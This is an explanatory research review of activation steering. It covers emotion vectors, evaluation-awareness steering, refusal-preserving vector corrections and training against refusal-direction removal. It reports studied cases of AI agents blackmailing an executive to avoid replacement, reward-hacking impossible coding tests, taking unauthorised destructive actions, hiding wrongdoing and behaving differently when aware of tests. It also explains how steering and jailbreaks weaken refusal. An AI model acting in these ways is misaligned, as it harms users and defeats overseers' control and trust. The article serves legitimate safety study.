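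The post proposes that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use different personas in different contexts, so a ruthless persona can appear in coding tasks while ordinary conversations look fine. This would explain why misconduct is sometimes narrow, and why a vector about grading might trigger it. But allowing a new persona for each context also makes the account harder to test, because it can then explain almost any pattern after the fact. To be useful for steering, the account would have to predict which behaviours a new vector will change before anyone measures them.

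## Emotion steering and misconduct by agents

Emotion vectors are a good way to test such predictions because most people have firm expectations about how a calm or desperate person behaves. The main experiments involve agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as email or a code editor. Agents can cause harm that nobody asked for, such as blackmailing someone on their own initiative. When steering changes how often they do this, weaker refusal isn't the obvious explanation, because there was no request for blackmail to refuse.

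Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that a model may represent emotions because it needs some grasp of them to predict human writing. An angry customer, for example, writes a different message from a satisfied one. When later training teaches the model to play an assistant, it may use the same representations to fill in how that character behaves. Anthropic notes that none of this shows whether models feel anything.

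### Vectors for 171 emotions

Anthropic's researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, follows this method. To build each emotion's vector, it averages the activations over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, then subtracts the mean for all the stories from the mean for stories about that emotion. It then removes from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionless dialogues, using enough directions to cover half of that variation. This should take out differences in topic, syntax and style. Because the mean for all the stories is subtracted, the "desperate" vector represents what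 distinguishes desperation from the other emotions.

Anthropic checked the vectors on a large collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages that express its emotion. The vectors also responded to changes in meaning when the wording barely changed. When the researchers edited a user's message about taking a painkiller to raise the dose to a life-threatening level, activity along "afraid" rose and activity along "calm" fell. In another test, the model chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 64, and tended to prefer those that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Adding one of these vectors while the model read an option made the model favour that option more.

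Many emotion vectors overlap heavily. In Gemma, the cosine similarity was 0.97 between "afraid" and "scared" and −0.80 between "disturbed" and "smug". A single direction running from unpleasant to pleasant emotions accounted for 32 to 39% of the variation among the vectors at every layer tested. Adding one emotion vector therefore also moves the model along many others, so a change in behaviour after adding "desperate" may not be specific to desperation.

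Researchers often set the strength of an emotion vector relative to the length of the activation, so at a strength of 0.05, the added vector is a twentieth as long as the activation. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) uses this scale for the emotion vectors it applies to an agent.

### Blackmail and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the blackmail test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails show that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Anthropic found that adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced particularly extreme replies. The released model rarely uses blackmail in these tests.

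Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The blackmail rate could therefore fall without the model behaving any better. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, yet adding one and subtracting the other both increased blackmail, so how pleasant an emotion is can't explain these results by itself.

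The second test used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution can meet. In one, the model had to sum lists of numbers faster than is possible in general, but all the lists in the tests shared a property that allowed a shortcut. Using the shortcut is a reward hack, a solution that passes the tests without doing the task. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the code passed the tests. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less often, which suggests that the "desperate" vector contributes to cheating.

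When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated more, and its written reasoning included capitalised outbursts and open questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion, so anyone monitoring the text for distress would have missed the change.

An added vector can make one course of action more likely than another without making emotional words likely, because the model computes the two likelihoods from the same activation through different components. Training that rewards a composed tone could also keep the wording steady while the choice of action changes. Both explanations fit the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

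### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Five days later, Anthropic published results that seem to show the opposite. They appear in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. The researchers studied destructive actions, which are steps that are hard to undo and that the user hasn't authorised, such as deleting files or altering a live database. They took transcripts from the company's own use of its coding agent, cut them off just before a destructive action, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there.

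Adding vectors for pleasant emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for being perfectionist, cautious or analytical. The table shows these results alongside those for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Change to activations | Blackmail (Sonnet 4.5) | Cheating on code (Sonnet 4.5) | Destructive actions (Mythos Preview) |
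|---|---|---|---|
| Add "desperate" | More | More | – |
| Add "calm" | Less | Less | – |
| Add "peaceful" or "relaxed" | – | – | More |
| Add "anger" | More, at moderate strength | – | – |
| Add "frustration" or "paranoia" | – | – | Less |
| Subtract "nervous" | More | – | – |

The sign of the effect is surprising because people tend to associate calm with good judgement, and the first two tests seemed to confirm that. In Gemma, the vectors for "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" cluster together. If they are as close in Claude, steering with similar vectors reduced misconduct in one model and increased it in another.

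Anthropic's tentative explanation is that pleasant emotions push the model to act now, while unpleasant ones make it stop and think, somewhat as people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act. Thinking before a step generally made destructive actions less likely, apparently because it drew attention to the risks. A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the model acts destructively in 10% of cases when it thinks first and 50% when it doesn't. If it thinks first half the time, the overall rate is

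0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

If a "relaxed" vector halves how often it thinks first, the rate becomes

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%

The model is no more inclined to destroy anything in either situation. It simply pauses less often.

This could reconcile the two studies. In the blackmail scenario, the model decides to blackmail by reasoning about its position, so more deliberation wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The result for "nervous" in Sonnet 4.5 also fits, since removing hesitation increased misconduct there too. Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the steering while making the model think either before every action or before none. If emotion vectors affect destructive actions only by changing how often the model deliberates, their effect should disappear.

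Two features of the Mythos study make general disturbance an unlikely explanation. Anthropic measured each effect as the rate with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted, so any damage that is the same in both directions cancels out, though this difference can't show how either rate compares with the unsteered model's. The same pattern also appeared without steering. In otherwise similar transcripts, the vectors for pleasant emotions were more active on turns just before a destructive action than on turns just before the model stopped to think, while those for unpleasant emotions and rigour were less active.

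### When steering towards misconduct prevents it

Anthropic also steered with sparse autoencoder features for transgressions, and found that strongly amplifying such a feature often suppressed the transgression. In one transcript, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched the computer's memory for credentials it needed but lacked. Subtracting this feature led the model to attempt the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount of it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misconduct more frequent, and stronger amplification then suppressed it.

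Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the act and a negative judgement of it, so that a small increase makes the idea more prominent, while a large one activates a circuit for guilt or refusal that overrides it. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represented unpleasant, high-arousal emotions. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of 0.13. These overlaps are modest, and Anthropic picked the highest values from its whole set of emotion vectors, but the largest cosine between the feature and any of 171 random vectors with 4,096 entries would typically be only about 0.04.

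The result also shows a limit of testing whether an effect reverses with the sign of the steering strength. An effect in the same direction for both signs normally suggests that steering has disrupted the model in general. Here both signs reduced the credential search, but the model stayed coherent and its behaviour changed in a different way under each sign. This difference was visible only in the text of the answers.

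Developers also cannot assume that a vector will have the same effect in the next version of a model. Anthropic compared versions of Mythos Preview from different stages of its later training and found that the effect of steering with a given feature had often changed.

### A replication with a high baseline

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment on Gemma 4 31B, running each condition 100 times. It added or subtracted the vectors at layer 40 of 60, with a coefficient of 0.05.

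| Condition | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| "Calm" subtracted | 91% |
| "Desperate" added | 89% |
| No steering | 86% |
| "Calm" added | 82% |

The order is the same as in Claude, but the differences are small. With 100 runs per condition, the difference between two rates near 86% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so the three-point rise from adding "desperate" could easily be chance. Even the nine-point difference between subtracting and adding "calm" is less than two standard errors. *Gemotions* presents that spread as demonstrating a causal influence, but these numbers are too weak to support that conclusion.

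The unsteered rate of 86% leaves little room for an increase. Comparing odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) can allow for this. Subtracting "calm" multiplied the odds of blackmail by about 1.6. The same factor would raise a starting rate of 22%, like Claude's, to about 32%. A moderate effect may therefore have looked small because the baseline was high.

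It doesn't explain as easily why adding "calm" achieved so little, since the blackmail rate could have fallen by up to 86 points. Perhaps the scenario pushes Gemma so firmly towards blackmail that a vector of this strength rarely changes the outcome. The project also used a compressed, four-bit version of the model and tested no random vector. Its evidence that Gemma represents emotions in an orderly way is much stronger than its evidence that those representations control blackmail.

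### Unrelated vectors that change behaviour

Random vectors had fairly small effects on refusal. For agents, the picture is less reassuring.

Researchers also steer models to suppress their internal recognition of being tested, to see whether good behaviour depends on it. Bloom's Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5 with the blackmail scenario, in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated news summary of the team's post, unrelated vectors changed the blackmail rate about as much as vectors built to suppress recognition of a test.

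One of these controls came from two sentences about a woman putting a book on the bottom or the top shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to remark that it was in a test, and it didn't blackmail anyone. Some effects also reversed as the steering strength increased. The team monitored scores on mathematics and tool use to check that steering hadn't wrecked the model's abilities.

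The book vector's effect isn't general disturbance in the usual sense, because the two signs had opposite effects. More probably, the vector had a small accidental component along some direction that matters in this scenario. The team added its vectors at every layer at once, which could make such accidents important. In a made-up model with 60 layers, suppose each layer receives a vector a tenth as long as the activation, with an accidental cosine of 0.05 to the direction that matters. If these pushes all point the same way and simply add up, the total is

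60 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.3

or 30% of the activation's length. If their signs varied randomly between layers, the total would typically be about 4%. But the vectors for all the layers come from the same pair of sentences, so their accidental components may well agree.

Anthropic used similar controls when it steered an early version of Mythos Preview against signs of being tested. It also steered all layers, at a strength of 0.1, and its control vectors came from pairs such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. The control vectors had only modest or statistically insignificant effects. The outcome measure may account for part of the difference. Anthropic averaged scores over many audit scenarios, where accidental effects can cancel out, whereas the British team's main result concerns one scenario with one decisive choice.

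Such scenarios appear to be unusually sensitive. The random vector greatly changed the leaking rate in the commenter's replication of *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*. On a different kind of test, the same vector at the same strength left all six reported scores for traits such as agreeableness and power-seeking within five points of the unsteered model's. Agents take many steps, and a small early change can alter the rest of a run.

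The control problem affects some emotion results more than others. Anthropic built each emotion vector from roughly 1,200 stories, so most accidental differences between texts should average out, unlike those between two sentences about a bookshelf. The Mythos results also rest on groups of vectors with consistent effects. But raising the blackmail rate with one vector in one scenario isn't enough to show that the emotion it's named after explains the effect, even if reversing the vector lowers the rate.

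A better control would use many vectors from unrelated contrasts, matched in length and tested at the same layers. With 19 such vectors, a meaningless twentieth would have the largest effect only 5% of the time. Smith reports that the British team considers Anthropic's conclusions probably right but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

### Emotions or situations?

Even a well-controlled effect does not show what the vector represents. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may be proxies for the model's representation of its situation: how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo its actions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories would capture these features too. On this account, the "desperate" vector's activation falls when a shortcut appears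 because the model's options are no longer narrowing.

This account fits the studies' conflicting results fairly well. Desperation goes with having no way forward, when an agent tends towards extreme measures. Pleasant emotions go with having a clear path and the right tools, when an agent tends to press ahead. Both tendencies can lead to misconduct. The account would also explain why paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect in Mythos Preview, since both belong to situations that call for care.

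Peiris also cites a case in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose during the genuine attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. It spiked again when the model doubted the trick, and then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented a wrong proof. The vectors seem to have followed the model's apparent progress. That doesn't rule out emotions, because people also feel relieved by wrong answers they believe.

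Other parts of the argument are weaker. Peiris reasons that if desperation drove the cheating, steering toward it should have produced visibly desperate text. But in both people and models, a representation can influence actions without influencing tone. Peiris later says that steering in the same experiment changed the tone but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of what Anthropic found. The situational account is also very flexible, since almost any action can count as the natural continuation of some situation.

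The two accounts make different predictions. Early versions of Mythos Preview twice hid something they had done wrong, and Anthropic reported autoencoder features for those episodes but no emotion readings. Peiris proposes measuring both. If features for concealment are strongly active while all the emotion vectors do not change, the relevant representations lie outside the emotion vectors. Monitoring desperation, which Anthropic has suggested as an early warning of misconduct, would then miss deliberate concealment.

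### Shared pathway, new motive or disturbance?

General disturbance of the model is a poor explanation for the results in Claude, because vectors that Anthropic built in the same way had opposite effects. Accidental components in the vector remain a serious possible explanation for any result that rests on one vector and one scenario, including the blackmail rates in Gemma.

There is little evidence that emotion vectors give a model new motives. The clearest hint comes from strong "anger" steering, under which the model gave up its leverage by exposing the affair, as if punishing someone mattered more than saving itself. A change in how often the model stops to think would be enough to explain destructive actions.

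Some unpleasant emotions may share a pathway with refusal. The "unsafe and risky code" feature is closest to disgust and rage, and amplifying it made the model refuse. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "angry" vector was active while the model recognised that a request would exploit young, low-income users. The results for neuroticism in Llama and nervousness in Qwen also suggest a shared pathway. Desperation doesn't fit this pattern, so not all unpleasant emotions can share the pathway.

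Most plausibly, emotion vectors mainly change how readily a model acts on options it is already considering, partly through representations of caution that refusal also uses. To test whether these shared representations are involved, researchers could steer a model with the "peaceful" vector while holding the refusal signal in later layers at its unsteered value. If destructive actions still increase, the vector must be working through something other than that signal.

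## Removing the safety cost from a steering vector

Searching for a steering vector that produces a trait but leaves refusal intact tests whether the two can be changed separately. If they can't, no such vector exists. The search is also useful to developers, who want the trait without making the model less safe.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, removing the standard refusal direction from a steering vector undid only about a fifth of the vector's effect on safety. Li and Kasneci instead used training to find the direction to remove.

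### Learning which direction to remove

They start from a steering vector v and a random unit vector b. The corrected vector is

v* = c [v − (v · b) b]

where the number c restores the original length. Training adjusts only b and leaves the model's weights alone. It has one objective, to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and two constraints.

For the objective, Li and Kasneci collected 1,844 harmful requests, left some plain and put others inside one of three jailbreak templates. They recorded the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answers and listed 10 to 17 tokens typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". If such a token t has probability p₀(t) without steering and p*(t) with the corrected vector, the safety loss is

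Σ p₀(t) log [p₀(t) / p*(t)]

summed over the listed tokens and averaged over positions and requests. If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, that token adds 0.8 × log 2 ≈ 0.55 to the loss. If steering raises it to 0.9, the token adds about −0.09. Training therefore also rewards refusing more often than the unsteered model does.

The effect constraint preserves the trait. On 800 to 900 prompts that elicit it, the corrected vector must give almost the same next-token probabilities as the original over 16 tokens, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.003 or 0.005, depending on the model. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the false-refusal constraint keeps refusal tokens from becoming more likely than they are without steering.

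The training combines all three in one number:

L = L_safety + λₑ (L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f (L_false − ε_f)

Here εₑ and ε_f are the tolerances, and the weights λₑ and λ_f set how strongly L penalises breaking each constraint. In each round, the optimiser first changes b slightly to reduce L, with the weights fixed. It then raises the weight of any constraint that b violates and lowers the weight of any that b satisfies, though never below zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, an effect loss of 0.007 against a tolerance of 0.003 would raise λₑ by 0.25 × 0.004 = 0.001. The weights stop changing much once b roughly satisfies both constraints, although b is not guaranteed to be the best possible direction. Correcting one vector took 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

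### Attack success after the correction

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, the three traits that were easiest to steer. They used plain requests, the three templates from training and three automated attacks not used in training. The table gives the mean attack success rate at a strength of 1, with the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

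| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% of the average rise in Qwen2.5-7B, 45% in Qwen2.5-14B and 15% in Llama. The learned removal undid 93% in Llama and more than 100% in both Qwen models.

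The benefit carried over to the unseen attacks even at a strength of 1.5, which is at least three times the strength used in training. In Qwen2.5-14B, the original vectors raised the success rate of one automated attack by 47.7 percentage points, while the corrected ones raised it by 1.4. In Llama, the increases were 29.9 and 1.7 points.

Averaged over the three traits, no attack's success rate rose more than five points above the unsteered rate at any strength tested. The result was weaker for corrigibility in Llama. At a strength of 1.5, prefix injection still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, though this was less than the 47.2-point increase with the original vector.

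The safety loss covers only the first four tokens, where Xiong and colleagues found that steering changes predictions most. The attack tests evaluated whole answers, so they would have detected a refusal that soon turned into compliance. But the correction may do little against an attack that gets past those first tokens.

### Keeping the trait and the harmless answers

A judge model rated how strongly open-ended answers showed each trait, on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, the corrected vectors produced 105% of the original change in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. For positive strengths in Qwen2.5-14B, they produced only about 75%.

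That loss may come from the extra safety, since the correction took this model's attack success rate below its unsteered level. In a test with the power-seeking vector, a tolerance of 0.001 kept 93% of the effect, and the attack success rate was still 2.7 points below the unsteered level. Loosening the tolerance to 0.01 lowered the rate by only another 1.3 points but kept just 40% of the effect.

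At strengths of 1 and −1, the corrected vectors raised the false refusal rate on XSTest by at most 3.2 points compared with no steering. When Li and Kasneci dropped the false-refusal constraint for the corrigibility vector in Llama, the rate rose by 13.2 points instead. Without either constraint, it rose by 50.4 points, and the trait score fell because the model refused most questions.

### Is it really removal?

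Because the correction rescales v after removing a direction, it can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees away. For a target w, choosing b along the part of v perpendicular to w leaves only the part of v that points along w, and rescaling restores the original length.

In the earlier two-number model, the first number is the refusal signal and the steering vector is v = (−0.3, 0.95). Removing the direction b = (0.954, −0.301) and rescaling gives (0.3, 0.95). The attribute is as strong as before, but the vector now pushes towards refusal. Safer answers therefore don't prove that the correction removed a harmful part of the original vector, because it may have added something that offsets the harm.

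Li and Kasneci trained at positive and negative strengths, so the correction is less likely to simply add a push towards refusal, which would reverse with the sign. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vectors reduced one automated attack's success rate below its level without steering, by 19 points at strength 1 and 32 points at −1. Neither removing a harmful component nor adding a push towards refusal easily explains a reduction at both strengths. Perhaps any sizeable vector disrupts this kind of jailbreak. Researchers could test this with random vectors of the same length.

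Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight directions at once, and found no better balance between safety and the trait. They suggest that a low-dimensional correction captures the loss of safety, but this comparison can't show how many dimensions are involved. Let p be the part of a steering vector v that lies in the space being removed. Removing the whole space leaves v − p, and so does removing the single direction p/‖p‖. Since removing one direction from v can have the same effect as removing eight, the differences in results must come from the training.

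The directions learned for different traits provide better evidence of a shared component. Their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, far above chance. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed that average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used in training. The original sycophancy vector raised mean attack success by 10.6 points, and the corrected one raised it by 4.7. They had not fitted the average to this vector, so an offset tailored to it can't explain the improvement.

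A direction trained specifically for the sycophancy vector worked better still, bringing the attack success rate 5.5 points below the unsteered model's. But the original vector had raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 points out of 10, so there was hardly any effect to preserve. The result for a vector that shortens answers is more convincing. That vector raised attack success by 8.0 points before correction and lowered it by 12.3 points afterwards, and the answers stayed just as short.

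### Vectors that look safe on plain requests

The jailbreaks in the training data may have been essential. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) tried to reduce false refusals while preserving justified ones, but used only plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to preserve them. It tested five steering methods on four models with up to eight billion parameters.

Partial orthogonalisation resembles Li and Kasneci's correction. The method computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified refusals, removes an adjustable amount of the second from the first, and ablates what remains of the first from the activations. The table shows how the share of harmful answers changed with this method. The jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests.

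| Model | Plain harmful requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% → 6% | 45% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% → 7% | 40% → 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 4% | 8% → 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8% → 4% | 40% → 50% |

A developer who tested only plain requests would see little or no loss of safety, but under jailbreaks the rate of harmful answers rose by 5 to 30 percentage points across all five methods. For the other four methods, the researchers tried to protect justified refusals by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. Vectors built without those examples performed about the same, both on plain requests and under jailbreaks.

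To explain this, Goyal and Daumé III plotted the activations in two dimensions. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that makes a model more willing to answer harmless requests is likely to affect both. The plot leaves out most of the information in the activations, but the explanation fits the earlier account that jailbreaks bring harmful requests close to the refusal threshold.

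They found a similar weakness when they steered models to rely on a supplied passage over their own memory. The models mostly stayed accurate without a passage, but an irrelevant one lowered their accuracy by 10 to 25 points more than expected from the unsteered models. Checking a related behaviour under ordinary conditions can therefore miss side effects in other cases too.

Goyal and Daumé III warn that tuning a vector on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones. Li and Kasneci's tests on three unseen attacks partly address this concern. Reducing false refusals may also be an unusually hard case, because the trait being changed is itself a form of refusal.

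### Steering only some prompts

A developer could also avoid the safety cost by not steering harmful requests at all. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used this idea to add a refusal vector only to chosen prompts. They computed a second vector, c, that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In simplified form, the rule is

h' = h + αv if |cos(h, c)| > θ, and h' = h otherwise

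A search over the training data sets the layer, the threshold θ, and whether values above or below θ trigger the steering. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, this conditional steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, but refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

To protect refusal from a trait vector, the developer would steer only prompts that the test classifies as harmless. The safety cost would then depend on how many harmful requests the test misses. Suppose it missed 20% of them in Qwen2.5-14B. With the average rates from the table, attack success would be

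0.8 × 9.0% + 0.2 × 26.8% ≈ 12.6%

This calculation is probably optimistic. The requests the test misses are likely to be jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as harmless, and steering often does the most damage on those.

Such tests can also wrongly flag harmless prompts. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied conditional refusal steering to three models, and all three scored zero on two mathematics benchmarks. The researchers conclude that the rule misclassified the problems as harmful requests. When Siu and colleagues used conditional steering to reduce bias, it also triggered too often, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions they had used to set the threshold.

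AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, replaces the on–off switch with a vector that depends on the activation:

h' = h + λMPh

The matrix P removes from an activation h the directions that activations on harmless prompts occupy. The remaining directions are called their null space. The researchers then fit the matrix M so that the added vector, MPh, is close to the refusal vector for harmful prompts. Suppose harmless activations always have the form (x, y, 0). P keeps only the third number, so the added vector is exactly zero for every harmless prompt. A harmful prompt with activation (2, 1, 1.5) becomes (0, 0, 1.5), which M turns into a push towards refusal. In real models, harmless activations have at least a small component in almost every direction, so the researchers treat the weakest directions as empty. The added vector is then nearly zero on harmless prompts.

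The AlphaSteer paper tests its method against seven kinds of jailbreak. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 48% of the attacks and answered 92.4% of harmless XSTest prompts. Steering with the refusal vector on every prompt raised resistance to 100%, but the model answered only 4% of the harmless prompts. With AlphaSteer, it resisted 91.9% of attacks and answered 91.2% of harmless prompts. Resistance with AlphaSteer reached 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B and 98.2% in Gemma 2 9B.

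*TERM* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports false refusal rates of 4.4% to 20.8% for AlphaSteer. The highest rate is for Gemma, but that model already refused 18% of the same prompts without steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a separate steering strength for each token and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than AlphaSteer.

The null-space constraint protects only harmless prompts that resemble those used to compute P. A jailbreak could also avoid the refusal push by keeping its activation within the directions that harmless prompts occupy. The plots by Goyal and Daumé III suggest that jailbreaks move activations toward those of harmless prompts, but AlphaSteer's results imply that most of the tested attacks still differed enough to be detected.

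AlphaSteer strengthens refusal and doesn't steer other traits. But researchers could swap the roles of its harmful and harmless prompts, so that a trait vector nearly vanishes on harmful requests. This would need to work on jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests. The projection could also remove much of the trait if harmful and harmless activations mostly occupy the same directions.

### What separability shows

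With the corrected vectors, a model can become more corrigible, for example, without becoming much easier to jailbreak. These traits can therefore be steered largely separately from refusal, at least in the models tested. They may still share attention heads or other components with refusal, if a well-chosen vector can change a component's effect on the trait without changing its effect on refusal.

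Separability also doesn't show why the original vectors weakened refusal. The correction could have worked because those vectors overlapped with several refusal directions, or because they had an effect in later layers that the new vector avoids or offsets.

Three traits are too few to support a general rule. If a correction worked for only 37% of all traits, it would still work for all three traits in a random sample about 5% of the time. Li and Kasneci also chose the traits because they were easy to steer, and made all three vectors from the same kind of multiple-choice questions. They tested three more vectors, for sycophancy, short-term reward and short answers, but only in Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors for truthfulness, emotions or whole personas might behave differently, and so might models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

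Preserving refusals also doesn't make the trait safe. A corrected power-seeking vector still makes the model seek power. An agent steered with it might take harmful actions that nobody requested, and neither the objective nor the constraints would penalise them.

Correcting a steering vector helps developers avoid weakening a model's safeguards by accident, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse. Anyone who can change the model's activations can still add the original vector, or one built to suppress refusal. Only changes to the model itself could make it resist such vectors.

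## Safety training that withstands changes to activations

The value of a model's resistance to hostile vectors depends on who can steer it. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it themselves and add any vector. Customers of a hosted steering service, like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, can choose only from the features and strengths the provider offers. A developer can steer its own models, and so can outside auditors if the developer gives them access.

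Outsiders can't add vectors to a closed model's activations, because they only exchange text with the developer's servers, where the model runs. They can influence the activations only through their prompts. But some developers let customers fine-tune closed models, and weights can leak. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts open, leaked and tunable models as exposed to "tampering", meaning changes to weights or activations.

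### What prompts and fine-tuning do to activations

A prompt can move activations much as a steering vector does. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, collected four kinds of successful jailbreaks against three models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each kind, they measured how adding the jailbreak to harmful requests changed the mean activation. This change pointed against the refusal direction much more than chance would explain. When they reset the refusal component to its average for harmful requests without a jailbreak, the jailbreaks largely stopped working.

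This resembles the restoration test proposed earlier for steering vectors, and it suggests that the jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal. But it may overstate this effect, because jailbreaks probably succeed most often on requests whose refusal signal is weak to begin with. Resetting the signal to the average for those requests may add more than the jailbreak removed.

The evidence on fine-tuning is less direct. The vectors that Cao and colleagues made from harmful fine-tuning also led the original models to give harmful answers, so a vector can reproduce at least part of fine-tuning's effect.

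Steering tests can be informative even for a closed model. Che and colleagues trained 64 versions of Llama-3-8B to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, added one public version, and attacked all 65 with prompts and by tampering with their activations or weights. Versions that were vulnerable to changes in activations also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as much as secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute in 60. The versions came from only eight training methods, so they aren't 65 independent cases. Among nine models trained to refuse or comply, the researchers found no clear correlation between how well the two kinds of attack worked.

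### Training with disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while something disturbs its activations. Split the model at some layer into a first part f, which turns the text x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. If y is the desired answer and L the training loss, the method looks for weights that minimise

max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

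At each step, the method searches for the disturbance δ, no longer than ε, that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), δ is a vector added to the residual stream, so the model is trained against something close to an attacker's steering vector.

Yu and colleagues replaced the search with a disturbance they already knew to be harmful. Their method, refusal-feature adversarial training, removes the refusal direction from the activations in a share p of the training passes on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway:

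L = −p log P(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | x)

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 normally and 0.1 when the refusal direction is removed. If training removes the direction in half of the passes (p = 0.5), the loss is 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.11 ≈ 1.2, and nearly all of it comes from those passes. Training therefore pushes the model to refuse without relying on that direction. The direction changes as the weights change, so the researchers recomputed it every four steps. They also trained the model on harmless requests with helpful answers.

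The table shows the attack success rate when the researchers removed the refusal direction from the finished models.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Latent adversarial training | Refusal-feature training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | – | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | – | 18.8% |

Models remained nearly as useful after refusal-feature training. Llama still answered about 97% of 100 harmless XSTest prompts, and the largest drop was four percentage points, in Mistral. The method needed about a tenth of the computation of latent adversarial training.

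The comparison favours refusal-feature training because the test disturbed the model in the same way as the training. A harder test would remove several nearly independent refusal directions at once, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found. Some optimised prompts still worked on the trained Llama, often by getting it to respond in another language or an unusual style. Yu and colleagues suspect this happened because the instructions they used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform.

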